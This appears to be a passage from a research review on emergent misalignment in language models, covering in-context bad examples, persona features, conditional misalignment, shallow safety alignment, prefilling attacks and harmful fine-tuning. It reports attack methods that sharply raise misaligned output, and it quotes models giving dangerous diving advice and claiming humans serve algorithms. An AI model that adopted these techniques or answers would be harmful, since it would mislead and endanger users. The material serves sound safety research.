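*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether examples in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment in 11 models from Google, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and xAI. The prompts contained 16 examples of bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, followed by questions on other subjects. Betley and colleagues had earlier found no emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with up to 256 examples of insecure code in the prompt, although fine-tuning on such code does produce it.

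This time, misaligned answers appeared in all four model families, at rates from about 1% to 24% depending on the model and the type of example. When the examples contained harmful advice, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average rate, at 21.4%, while two of the Qwen models gave no misaligned answers. Without examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers.

Harmless examples also produced misaligned answers. When Afonin and colleagues used common misconceptions, such as the belief that red capes anger bulls, 24.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were misaligned. Two examples were enough to produce some misaligned answers, and the rate rose as the number increased to 32. Given two misconceptions and then asked whether humans should control AI, Gemini answered that humans serve the algorithms.

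This could be a persona effect, if the model inferred that it should play an untruthful character who also has other bad traits. Afonin and colleagues offer another explanation, that training teaches models both to give safe answers and to follow the pattern in their context, and here the two conflict. On this view, the model still recognizes that an answer is harmful but gives it because it fits the pattern.

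The main evidence comes from the models' written reasoning. In 67% of cases with a misaligned answer, the reasoning contained words such as "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless". When a user with no training planned to go scuba diving alone, Gemini weighed safe advice against the pattern of wrong answers in its reasoning and concluded that "safety warnings would break the pattern". It then told the user that nothing bad would happen. This looks more like an assistant completing an exercise than a reckless character giving an opinion, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused its answer.

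Afonin and colleagues also told the model in the prompt to prioritize either safety or the context. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after 16 common misconceptions.

| Model | No added instruction | Prioritize safety | Prioritize context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |
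| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |

Three models responded to both instructions as the conflict explanation predicts. Grok 4's rate fell when the instruction favoured safety but did not rise when it favoured context. But the results don't distinguish the conflict explanation from the persona account. An instruction to prioritize safety is also evidence that the Assistant is careful, and an instruction to follow the context makes the character in the examples a better guide to how the Assistant should behave.

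### The same text as demonstration and as document

The gap that Liu and colleagues found between demonstrations and documents is more useful for comparing the two explanations. Across ten sets of harmful answers on finance, demonstrations made 30.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers misaligned, compared with 0.6% for documents. Across ten sets on extreme sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gap was almost as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, health, physical risk or crime.

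Liu and colleagues then presented one set of financial answers in several other ways to find out which part of the format mattered.

| Presentation of the same harmful answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, with the next reply left open | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| Log of an assistant's replies, with an instruction to imitate them | 52.3% |
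| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

The instruction to imitate was harmless by itself. When the documents contained safe advice instead, the same instruction produced no misaligned answers.

Several of these results fit the persona account. A document written by someone else is weak evidence about the Assistant, and so is a reply that the prompt labels as a bad example. Similarly, models fine-tuned on insecure code don't become broadly misaligned if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, since a helpful assistant might then provide it. Liu and colleagues also found that a description of a misaligned persona could cause misalignment without any examples. In the financial version, the description led to misaligned answers 68.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% for demonstrations in the same experiment.

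The assistant log is harder to explain with the persona account. Harmful replies from the Assistant itself should be the best evidence of its character, but they had little effect without an instruction to imitate them. Liu and colleagues found the same when they put the harmful answers into a real conversation history as the model's own earlier turns. Without an instruction to continue in the same way, at most 4.8% of answers from either Gemini or Grok 4.1 were misaligned.

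With that instruction, the two models behaved differently. The table compares harmful answers given as the assistant's own turns with the same answers returned by a software tool.

| Model and subject | From the assistant | From a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 52.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 35.2% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 19.0% | 1.9% |

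Grok followed the harmful pattern mainly when it came from the assistant, as the persona account would suggest. Gemini followed it regardless of the source, which looks more like continuing a pattern on request. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following could explain why harmful content has such a strong effect when combined with an instruction to continue it, and they don't claim to have identified a single mechanism.

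Pattern continuation has its own difficulty, because the bad answers spread to unrelated questions. Picking up only a pattern of risky financial advice wouldn't explain why Gemini gave bad advice about loneliness after moving abroad. The pattern would have to be much more general, such as giving reckless answers to everything. A pattern that general is almost the same as a reckless persona, and a test that only counts reckless answers can't distinguish them.

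A better test would be whether the model shows traits of the character that aren't part of the pattern. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states. The number of states isn't part of any pattern in bird names, but a person from that period would know it. Gemini's answer about humans serving algorithms is less informative because it could reflect a hostile character or just be a third false statement.

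### Results that the equation doesn't explain

Under the belief-updating equation, adding examples of a bad persona should always make that persona more probable. But when Liu and colleagues added more demonstrations of bad financial advice, Gemini's rate of misaligned answers fell from about 40% with two to eight examples to 7.8% with 64. They used only one set of examples at each length, so the fall might be due to the particular examples added. If the fall is real, an equation with only two possibilities can't explain it. One possible explanation is that the model also assigns some probability to a third, such as that the user is trying to manipulate it, and that long runs of bad advice are stronger evidence for manipulation than for a bad persona.

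GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap because they gave no misaligned answers in either format. Each test used only 32 answers per format, and zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, so the tests could have missed a small effect. In terms of the equation, these models might have a very low prior for the bad persona or might treat the examples as very weak evidence for it, and a rate of zero fits either explanation.

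Steering also gave a less favourable result than it did for Bigelow and colleagues. Liu and colleagues found a direction in gpt-oss-20b's activations that was strongest when the prompt combined harmful content with an instruction to continue it. Steering against this direction reduced misaligned answers from 20.3% to 12.5% at best, which was no clearer an effect than steering along random directions had. Steering towards it didn't increase misaligned answers. The direction therefore seems to accompany the behaviour without causing it. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Liu and colleagues tested a different model and looked for a different kind of direction. But broad misalignment from prompts still lacks the causal evidence that exists for the yes-or-no questions.

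### What the account predicts for the resistance gap

In the equation, safety training can increase prompt resistance either by lowering b, which makes the bad persona initially less likely, or by lowering γ, which makes each bad example count for less. The two changes can protect equally well against a long prompt, but they have different consequences for fine-tuning.

Suppose that harmful fine-tuning works by raising the log prior odds, as steering does. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, but this assumption fits with evidence that bad examples strengthen some of the same persona directions whether they appear in a prompt or in training. In the earlier example, with b = −8 and γ = 1, suppose each training step adds 0.5 to the log odds. The table shows how much of each attack is needed to reach even odds.

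| Safety training | Shots needed | Fine-tuning steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 64 | 16 |
| Lowers the prior, from b = −8 to b = −16 | 256 | 32 |
| Halves the evidence from each shot, from γ = 1 to γ = 0.5 | 256 | 16 |

A test that used only prompts couldn't distinguish the last two rows at the point of even odds. Fine-tuning would distinguish them, because it gets harder when the prior is lowered but not when the evidence is halved. The persona account therefore predicts that safety training will create the largest gap between resistance to prompting and resistance to fine-tuning when it mainly teaches a model to disregard bad examples.

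Researchers could distinguish between the two changes by measuring, before and after safety training, how the model's behavior changes as examples are added to the prompt. Arora and colleagues found that instruction tuning mainly lowered the prior in Llama 3.1 8B, so on this account it should also have increased resistance to fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery's training greatly reduced the effect of each extra example, so it might have added little of that resistance. Neither study tested its models with harmful fine-tuning.

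The system message that Liu and colleagues used as a defence is an extreme case of the second kind. It instructed Gemini to treat part of the prompt as untrusted evidence, and it reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero in the main tests. Like the warnings that Anil and colleagues added to prompts, it can't increase weight resistance.

The account also predicts that fine-tuning that stops short of even odds should leave a model that behaves well by default but needs fewer bad examples in the prompt to misbehave. If eight training steps had already added 4 to the log odds in the example, the attacker would need 16 shots instead of 64. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes something similar in some models trained with measures to prevent emergent misalignment, such as mixing in more harmless data. These models behaved well on ordinary questions but became broadly misaligned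 when the questions contained cues from the harmful training. The prompts could have supplied the missing evidence, or the models may just have learned to associate the cues with bad behaviour. Prompting with bad examples that don't resemble the training data would be a cleaner test.

All these predictions assume that fine-tuning only changes which persona is likely. Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of this view, in which all fine-tuning amounts to giving the model more evidence, and think it is probably too strong. In one of their experiments, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss would decide which of two tasks it had to do, one it tended to prefer and one it tended to avoid. Asked to continue the user's message, the model gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. In many variants of this test, the pre-trained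 model that Claude was built from usually gave the two results about equal probability. Claude was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's, so later training had affected more than the choice of character for the Assistant's replies. If harmful fine-tuning also has such wider effects, a model could have lower weight resistance than its prior odds suggest.

A commenter on the post suggested asking roughly how many bits of evidence it would take to raise a hypothesis to a given probability in the model, where one bit doubles the odds. This might help with measurement, because it would give shots and training steps a common unit. The commenter also pointed out that fine-tuning usually gives each document more weight than pre-training did. An example might therefore provide a different number of bits in training than in a prompt, even if it is evidence about the same persona in both.

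### The risk of explaining every result afterwards

The most serious objection to the persona account is that it may be compatible with any result. Another commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues argued that its supporters could have explained the opposite of most of their evidence just as well. For example, most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if training on such code had left models well behaved, that would also have seemed to support the theory. The commenter asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

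One of the post's authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, because the assistant inserts security flaws for no apparent reason. The author thought that a lack of broad misalignment would not have been strong evidence against the theory, but that no one could reasonably have counted it as evidence for the theory. The author also argued that what matters is whether malicious behaviour becomes more common after training, and that emergent misalignment had persuaded many people who had been sceptical of persona explanations. The commenter conceded that the bird-name result was harder to explain away but maintained that hindsight had influenced the rest.

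The persona theory can be made to fit different results from the prompt experiments. A strong Assistant persona could explain why a model resists bad examples. If its resistance increases with more examples, the model may have inferred that the user is hostile. Even Gemini's reasoning about breaking the pattern can fit, because Marks and colleagues allow for a persona that is only acting the part of another. Each explanation may be true, but each requires adding an assumption to the theory to suit the result.

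*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers list two to five other explanations for a behaviour, such as instruction-following, role-play or confusion, and report which remain plausible after testing. Emergent misalignment after fine-tuning already has some specific rival explanations. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave worse answers to questions that were closer to the harmful training data in the original model's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and how bad the answers were. They conclude that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its personas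 distinct. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve its other personas, to see whether the Assistant still becomes misaligned.

The belief-updating equation is easier to prove wrong than the general account. Researchers could estimate its parameters from short prompts, publish the number of shots at which they expect a model to change its behaviour, and only then test longer prompts. They could also estimate the parameters before and after safety training, and use the change in b to predict whether harmful fine-tuning will take longer.

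## Fine-tuning as a change of the model's default persona

On the persona account, harmful fine-tuning changes a model's default persona, while a harmful prompt supplies evidence against it in one conversation only.

In the earlier example of the belief-updating equation, the bad persona began with log odds of −8, and the evidence from a prompt was the square root of the number of shots. A prompt with 49 shots therefore raises the log odds to −1, a probability of 27%. Fine-tuning that adds 7 to the log odds produces the same probability without any bad examples in the prompt. In the next conversation, the probability returns to 0.03% for the prompted model but stays at 27% for the fine-tuned model whether the user asks about medicine, money or holidays.

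Prompting and fine-tuning can lead to the same persona, but safety training that teaches a model to discount bad examples in its prompt blocks only the prompting route.

### A persona feature in GPT-4o

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning strengthens an existing persona comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which compared GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning. Individual activations are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of features, each corresponding to a direction in the model's activations. The autoencoder could use only 64 of its 2.1 million features for each token, which encourages each feature to represent something recognizable. The researchers trained it on activations from the pre-trained model, before any chat or safety training.

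They then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on insecure code and on eight kinds of bad advice, gave each model 44 questions, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made about 57% of answers misaligned without any harmful fine-tuning. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

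The same feature was also much more active on jailbreaks that tell a model to play an unrestricted character than on other jailbreaks. Its peak activation distinguished the two kinds with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Harmful fine-tuning therefore strengthens a feature that at least one kind of prompt also activates. But those jailbreaks describe a character, whereas a many-shot prompt only shows the character's answers, so the result doesn't show whether bad examples work in the same way.

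None of the ten features alone reproduced the full behaviour of any fine-tuned model. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced illegal recommendations but no additional factual errors, while models fine-tuned on bad advice made many such errors. Several of the other nine features represent kinds of sarcasm.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal and the assistant's identity, as we would expect if the default persona had changed. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Random features from the same pool almost never caused coherent misalignment, but only a fifth of the features that looked relevant did. The features that caused it most strongly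 could not always be used to remove it from a fine-tuned model.

Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the web documents that most strongly activated the harmful features. These documents didn't reliably produce emergent misalignment, but questions and answers that an AI model wrote from the same content did. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference in prompts, where demonstrations misaligned Gemini but documents had almost no effect. In both settings, text seems to affect the model most when it shows how the assistant answers, although the AI-written phrasing may also have contributed to the fine-tuning result.

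### Why narrow training produces a broad persona

It isn't obvious why a model trained on bad medical advice should acquire a bad character instead of just learning to give bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the broadly misaligned solution has a lower loss than the narrow one and is more stable. Gradient descent reduces the loss, so it would tend to find the broad solution first. If that solution is also stable, small further changes to the weights are less likely to undo it.

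*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* includes a related test that needs no training. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona lowered its loss on every set of bad advice and raised it on almost every set of good advice. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce loss by strengthening this persona, which would also strengthen all its other traits.

### Low-rank and full fine-tuning can move a model in opposite directions

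Fine-tuning doesn't always strengthen the persona. Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using either full or low-rank fine-tuning. To find a persona direction, they subtracted the model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned answers. They measured the cosine between this direction and the overall change in activations from fine-tuning. A positive cosine means that the model moved towards the persona.

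| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Low-rank, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Low-rank, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Each low-rank row comes from a single training run, but the main contrast appeared again in repeated runs. Over four runs of each method, models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after rank-32 fine-tuning and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. A random direction gave a cosine of about zero.

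Full fine-tuning on secure code also produced a negative cosine, meaning that it too moved the model away from the persona. Over four runs, the average cosine was −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code, a difference well within the variation between runs. The movement away therefore seems to be a general effect of full fine-tuning on this model, not a response to harmful data. Low-rank fine-tuning moved the model clearly towards the persona only when the code was insecure.

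Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small low-rank addition has too little capacity to learn to write insecure code as a specific skill, so training relies on a persona that already tends to behave badly, whereas full fine-tuning can change all the weights and teach the skill without the persona. Consistent with this, steering the original model towards the persona lowered its loss on insecure code, but the same steering made almost no difference after full fine-tuning. These loss measurements come from a single run.

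Full fine-tuning can still misalign a model. When Drake and Eberstadt used it to train the same model on bad medical advice, about 22% of answers were misaligned. In experiments by OpenAI's researchers, full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o. The low-rank effect also did not appear in smaller versions of Qwen2.5, since those with 7 and 14 billion weights stayed at or below about 2% misaligned answers at every rank. A model's resistance to misalignment by fine-tuning can therefore depend heavily on the training method and data. A developer who tested the larger Qwen model only with full fine-tuning on insecure code would miss its weakness to low-rank fine-tuning.

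### What happens when researchers remove the persona direction

If misalignment depends on the persona direction, blocking that direction during training should prevent it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. To find the relevant directions, Nadaf first had the model read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave four directions for each of four subjects. The sets of directions for different subjects overlapped far more than random sets would.

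Nadaf then removed these persona directions from the model's activations throughout harmful fine-tuning. Across three training seeds, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Because Nadaf found the directions by changing only the prompt, these results are some of the strongest evidence that prompts and fine-tuning use the same internal structure.

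An important limitation is that, without the persona directions, the model also failed to learn the narrow harmful behaviour it was being trained on, which fell from 90% to zero. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, or made it better behaved in general. Nadaf also measured the narrow behaviour using the same alignment scores as broad misalignment, so the two were bound to move together to some extent.

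Two further tests suggest that blocking these directions would be a poor defence against someone who can change the weights. When Nadaf removed the directions from a model that was already misaligned, only about 36% of the misalignment disappeared. When Nadaf instead left the activations alone and stopped the weight updates from following the same directions, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Those runs trained fewer of the model's matrices than the main experiment did, so their results aren't exactly comparable with it. Still, weight changes outside these directions could evidently produce the same behaviour.

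Drake and Eberstadt found a smaller benefit from removing a persona direction during low-rank fine-tuning on insecure code. Among coherent answers in ordinary prose, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. This was a single training run. When they steered away from the persona while fully fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. The increase appeared with all three training seeds, while steering along random directions gave 15.5% to 19.4%.

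The reversal makes sense if training compensates for the steering. Suppose a model fits the bad advice best when its activations reach 3 along the persona direction. Ordinary training moves them from 0 to 3. If researchers subtract 4 during training, the weights have to supply 7 to reach 3, and the activations rise to 7 when the subtraction stops. If researchers remove the direction instead, the value is zero whatever the weights supply, so supplying more doesn't improve the fit. Nadaf makes the same distinction between the two operations.

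The persona also differs somewhat from one dataset to another. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions they found after training on different kinds of bad data, correcting for the general tendency of activations to point the same way. The cosine similarity was 0.27 between insecure code and medical advice and only 0.04 between financial and sports advice, whereas separate runs on the same insecure code gave 0.75 to 0.84. Nadaf used a different measure and found much closer agreement, 0.90, among three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. How similar the personas are therefore depends partly on how researchers measure similarity.

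The Qwen studies give stronger evidence that prompting and fine-tuning bring out the same persona than that they do so in the same way. Prompts, low-rank fine-tuning and some full fine-tuning all involve persona directions, but weight changes can produce the same behaviour in several ways. Drake and Eberstadt found that steering the smaller model towards the persona during full fine-tuning on code produced no more misalignment than steering it in a random direction. Safety training that made the persona less likely might therefore protect well against one kind of fine-tuning and poorly against another.

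### Misalignment that appears only with certain prompts

*Conditional misalignment*, from April 2026, found that a harmless change to a prompt can greatly change how often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers. Such a change would matter little if fine-tuning only raised the persona's prior. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt.

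Little misalignment remained in this case. The 0.41% rate is about ten answers across three training runs with 800 answers each. Mixing the good and bad examples in one dataset left far more misalignment. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 25.0% with the coding prompt. Even with 20% insecure code, the rate with the coding prompt was 22.3%.

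A rise from 0.4% to 25% multiplies the odds by 83, which adds 4.4 to the log odds. With the numbers from the example at the start of this section, a many-shot prompt might need about 20 bad examples to provide that much evidence for a bad persona. A request for a Python string provides almost no evidence of bad character, and it has no such effect on the original model. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed how the model responds to this prompt as well as its default behaviour.

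In tests of inoculation prompting, some prompts had nearly the opposite effect to what their meaning would suggest. This method adds an instruction to the training prompts that explains the bad behaviour, so that the model has less reason to infer a bad character. It can work well. In one training run, Drake and Eberstadt described the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, and misalignment in Qwen fell from 4.75% to zero. *Conditional misalignment* trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When later prompts left out that instruction, seven of the copies called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. Yet some copies called themselves Hitler at substantial rates when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

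If that instruction had worked as evidence about the model's character, it should have made the Hitler persona less likely. Instead, it seems to have acted as a cue that the model had learned to associate with the persona. The researchers suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in contexts that share features with the training data.

If fine-tuning changes a model's default persona, it is harder to treat the effects of prompts and weights as separate. Fine-tuning that seems to have failed to misalign a model may have made it much easier to misalign with a particular kind of prompt, and a test that uses only standard questions would miss this. A measurement of the model's resistance to prompting may also no longer hold after even a little fine-tuning. The model's activations might help detect such changes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*,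 the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. When the researchers retrained a misaligned model on good health advice, its misalignment fell to 0.5%, but the feature's activity did not return to its original level.

### Does fine-tuning damage personas instead?

The default-persona explanation assumes that the model keeps its range of personas and switches between them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* argues that harmful fine-tuning also weakens the model's ability to hold any persona. The researchers asked two GPT and two Qwen models to play 100 characters and, as each character, to rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. They compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and versions fine-tuned on secure code.

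After training on insecure code, the characters' opinions became more extreme. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73% after insecure code and to 48% after secure code. The characters also became less consistent when asked the same question repeatedly. A measure of how stable their ratings were fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so much of the instability came from fine-tuning on code of any kind. None of the models showed a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so they had not simply become less capable.

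The researchers also looked for damage in the activations of a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. They gave it 1,000 persona descriptions and estimated how many directions carried the differences between them, using the participation ratio

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If four directions carry equal variance, the ratio is 4. If one carries 97% and the other three carry 1% each, it is about 1.06. In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure code than in the original model, and the fall was about 7 percentage points larger than after secure code. Moving every persona the same distance towards a villain would not change the ratio, so a simple shift can't explain the fall. But the extra fall averaged only half a percentage point across all 94 layers, and the researchers had only one training run for each kind of code.

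According to the paper, collapse and a change of default can happen together. Collapse alone would not easily explain why subtracting one persona direction suppresses misalignment, or why OpenAI could reverse misalignment in GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code. If the model had lost the distinctions between its personas, we would expect those distinctions to be harder to restore.

Even partial collapse could widen the resistance gap. Fine-tuning can do lasting damage to the model's personas, but a hostile prompt can't, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Safety training that makes the Assistant persona more likely may help the model withstand hostile prompts, but it wouldn't necessarily help the model keep that persona as its weights change.

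## Safety behaviour concentrated in the first words of a response

Unlike the persona account, which ties a model's safety to the character it plays, the shallow safety alignment account ties it to the first words of the response. If safety training mainly teaches a model to open with a refusal, any prompt or weight change that alters the opening can undo the training.

In the earlier example of a three-token answer, safety training made the whole answer a hundred times less likely by lowering only the probability of the first token. Once that token is in place, the rest still follows with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, as it did before the training.

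### Measuring where safety training acts

To find out which tokens safety training has affected, researchers compare the finished model with its base model, which has gone through pre-training only. Both models read the same harmful request and the same beginning of a harmful answer, and each gives probabilities for the next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart these probabilities are at position t:

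D_t = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, q(v) is the base model's probability for it, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models give every token the same probability.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that refuses and one that continues the harmful answer. At the first position, the base model gives the refusal a probability of 0.1 and the safety-trained model gives it 0.99, so the divergence between the two models is 2.22. Twenty tokens later, the base model gives the refusal 0.02 and the safety-trained model gives it 0.04, so the divergence is 0.008. Safety alignment is shallow when the divergence is large over the first few tokens and small after that.

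*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* found this pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with about 7 billion weights, using harmful answers to 330 requests. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found it in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later. Safety training had therefore changed the later tokens too, but by much less.

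### A refusal needs only a beginning

The chat version of Llama 2 began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested how much these words matter by supplying similar openings to base models. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests when it wrote the whole answer itself, but only 2.1% when the answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". With the same opening, the rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Because base models can already complete a refusal that has been started for them, safety training can look successful even if it does little more than teach a model to begin with those words.

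A harmful beginning has the opposite effect. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model went on to answer harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. This technique, called prefilling, leaves the weights unchanged, so it counts here as a test of resistance to prompting, although not every chatbot allows it. Other attacks change the opening less directly. Automated searches usually look for adversarial text that makes an agreeable opening more likely, and sampling many answers may eventually produce one that doesn't start with a refusal.

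### Why refusal training stays near the beginning

Ordinary training gives a model little practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model opens nearly all its responses to harmful requests with a refusal, it rarely reaches the middle of a harmful answer, where a penalty could teach it to stop.

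In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to models' tendency to continue whatever they have begun. When a model learns to copy an answer, the push on the score of each correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.99 for the first word of a refusal if that word has a probability of 0.01, but only 0.05 for a later word that already has a probability of 0.95 because the refusal is under way. Lyu and colleagues prove that training then changes the probabilities of the early tokens but barely changes those of the later ones.

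The proof assumes that the later probabilities are close to one. In the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but only to around 0.5, where the push from training is still half its maximum. The argument therefore explains why training affects later tokens less, but not why it would have no effect on them.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a different argument, which applies to training that lowers a model's expected harm while keeping it close to the base model. Let h be the expected harmfulness of the complete response, given the tokens so far. A token gets a training signal only if choosing another token would change h. Young measures each token's influence by the average squared change in h, and these influences add up to the total variance of harm.

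Suppose half of a model's responses are harmful, with a harm score of 1, and the rest score 0. If the first token determines whether a response is harmful, the expected harm h moves from 0.5 to 0 or 1. The first token's influence is then 0.25, and every later token's is zero. If the first token moves h only to 0.1 or 0.9 and the second determines the outcome, their influences are 0.16 and 0.09. Tokens after the outcome is determined receive no training signal about harm, however long training lasts. Young concludes that deeper alignment needs a different training objective rather than more data or better optimization. However, the proof assumes that the harmfulness of a response is known, while developers have to estimate it with a reward model that can be wrong.

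Preference data may add to the problem. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the features that distinguish a preferred response from a rejected one often appear in the early tokens.

### Fine-tuning changes the first tokens most

If safety depends on the first few words of a response, harmful fine-tuning should be able to remove it quickly. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful answers and measured the effect at each token position. Loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, because the original model gave refusals a high probability there. The model's token probabilities also changed most at these positions. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

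Fine-tuning on harmless data showed a similar pattern. Safety-trained models often begin ordinary answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help", but the answers in many fine-tuning datasets start directly with the content. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first tokens, which may also disturb refusals. Most of the damage came early in training. When Llama was trained on dialogue summaries, 22.1% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful after ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600.

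These measurements show that the opening changes most, but not that those changes cause the loss of safety. Restraining the changes tests causation more directly.

### Restraining the first tokens during fine-tuning

Qi, Panda and colleagues designed a fine-tuning objective that slows learning at a token once its probability has risen. It multiplies the ordinary gradient at position t by

w_t = 2/(1 + e^(β_t r_t))

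where r_t is the logarithm of the token's current probability divided by its probability before fine-tuning, and β_t sets the strength of the restraint. At the start r_t is zero, so the weight is 1 and learning proceeds as usual. If a token has become ten times more probable, the weight falls to 0.02 with β_t = 2 but only to 0.89 with β_t = 0.1. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all the others.

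With this restraint, fine-tuning on harmful answers raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. Both models still learned harmless tasks well, although Llama's accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Restraining every token worked less well. A weak restraint left Llama's harmful rate at 86.2%, and a strong one cut it to 0.5% but also reduced accuracy in mathematics to 2.1%. The method also needed a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, without which the harmful rate was 29.1%.

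This is good evidence that fine-tuning undoes refusals largely through the first few tokens, at least in these two models. But the method doesn't make the models themselves more resistant, because someone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune them with the ordinary objective. It also gives a model no practice at recovering from a bad beginning, so there is no reason to expect it to help against prefilling.

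### Training a model to recover

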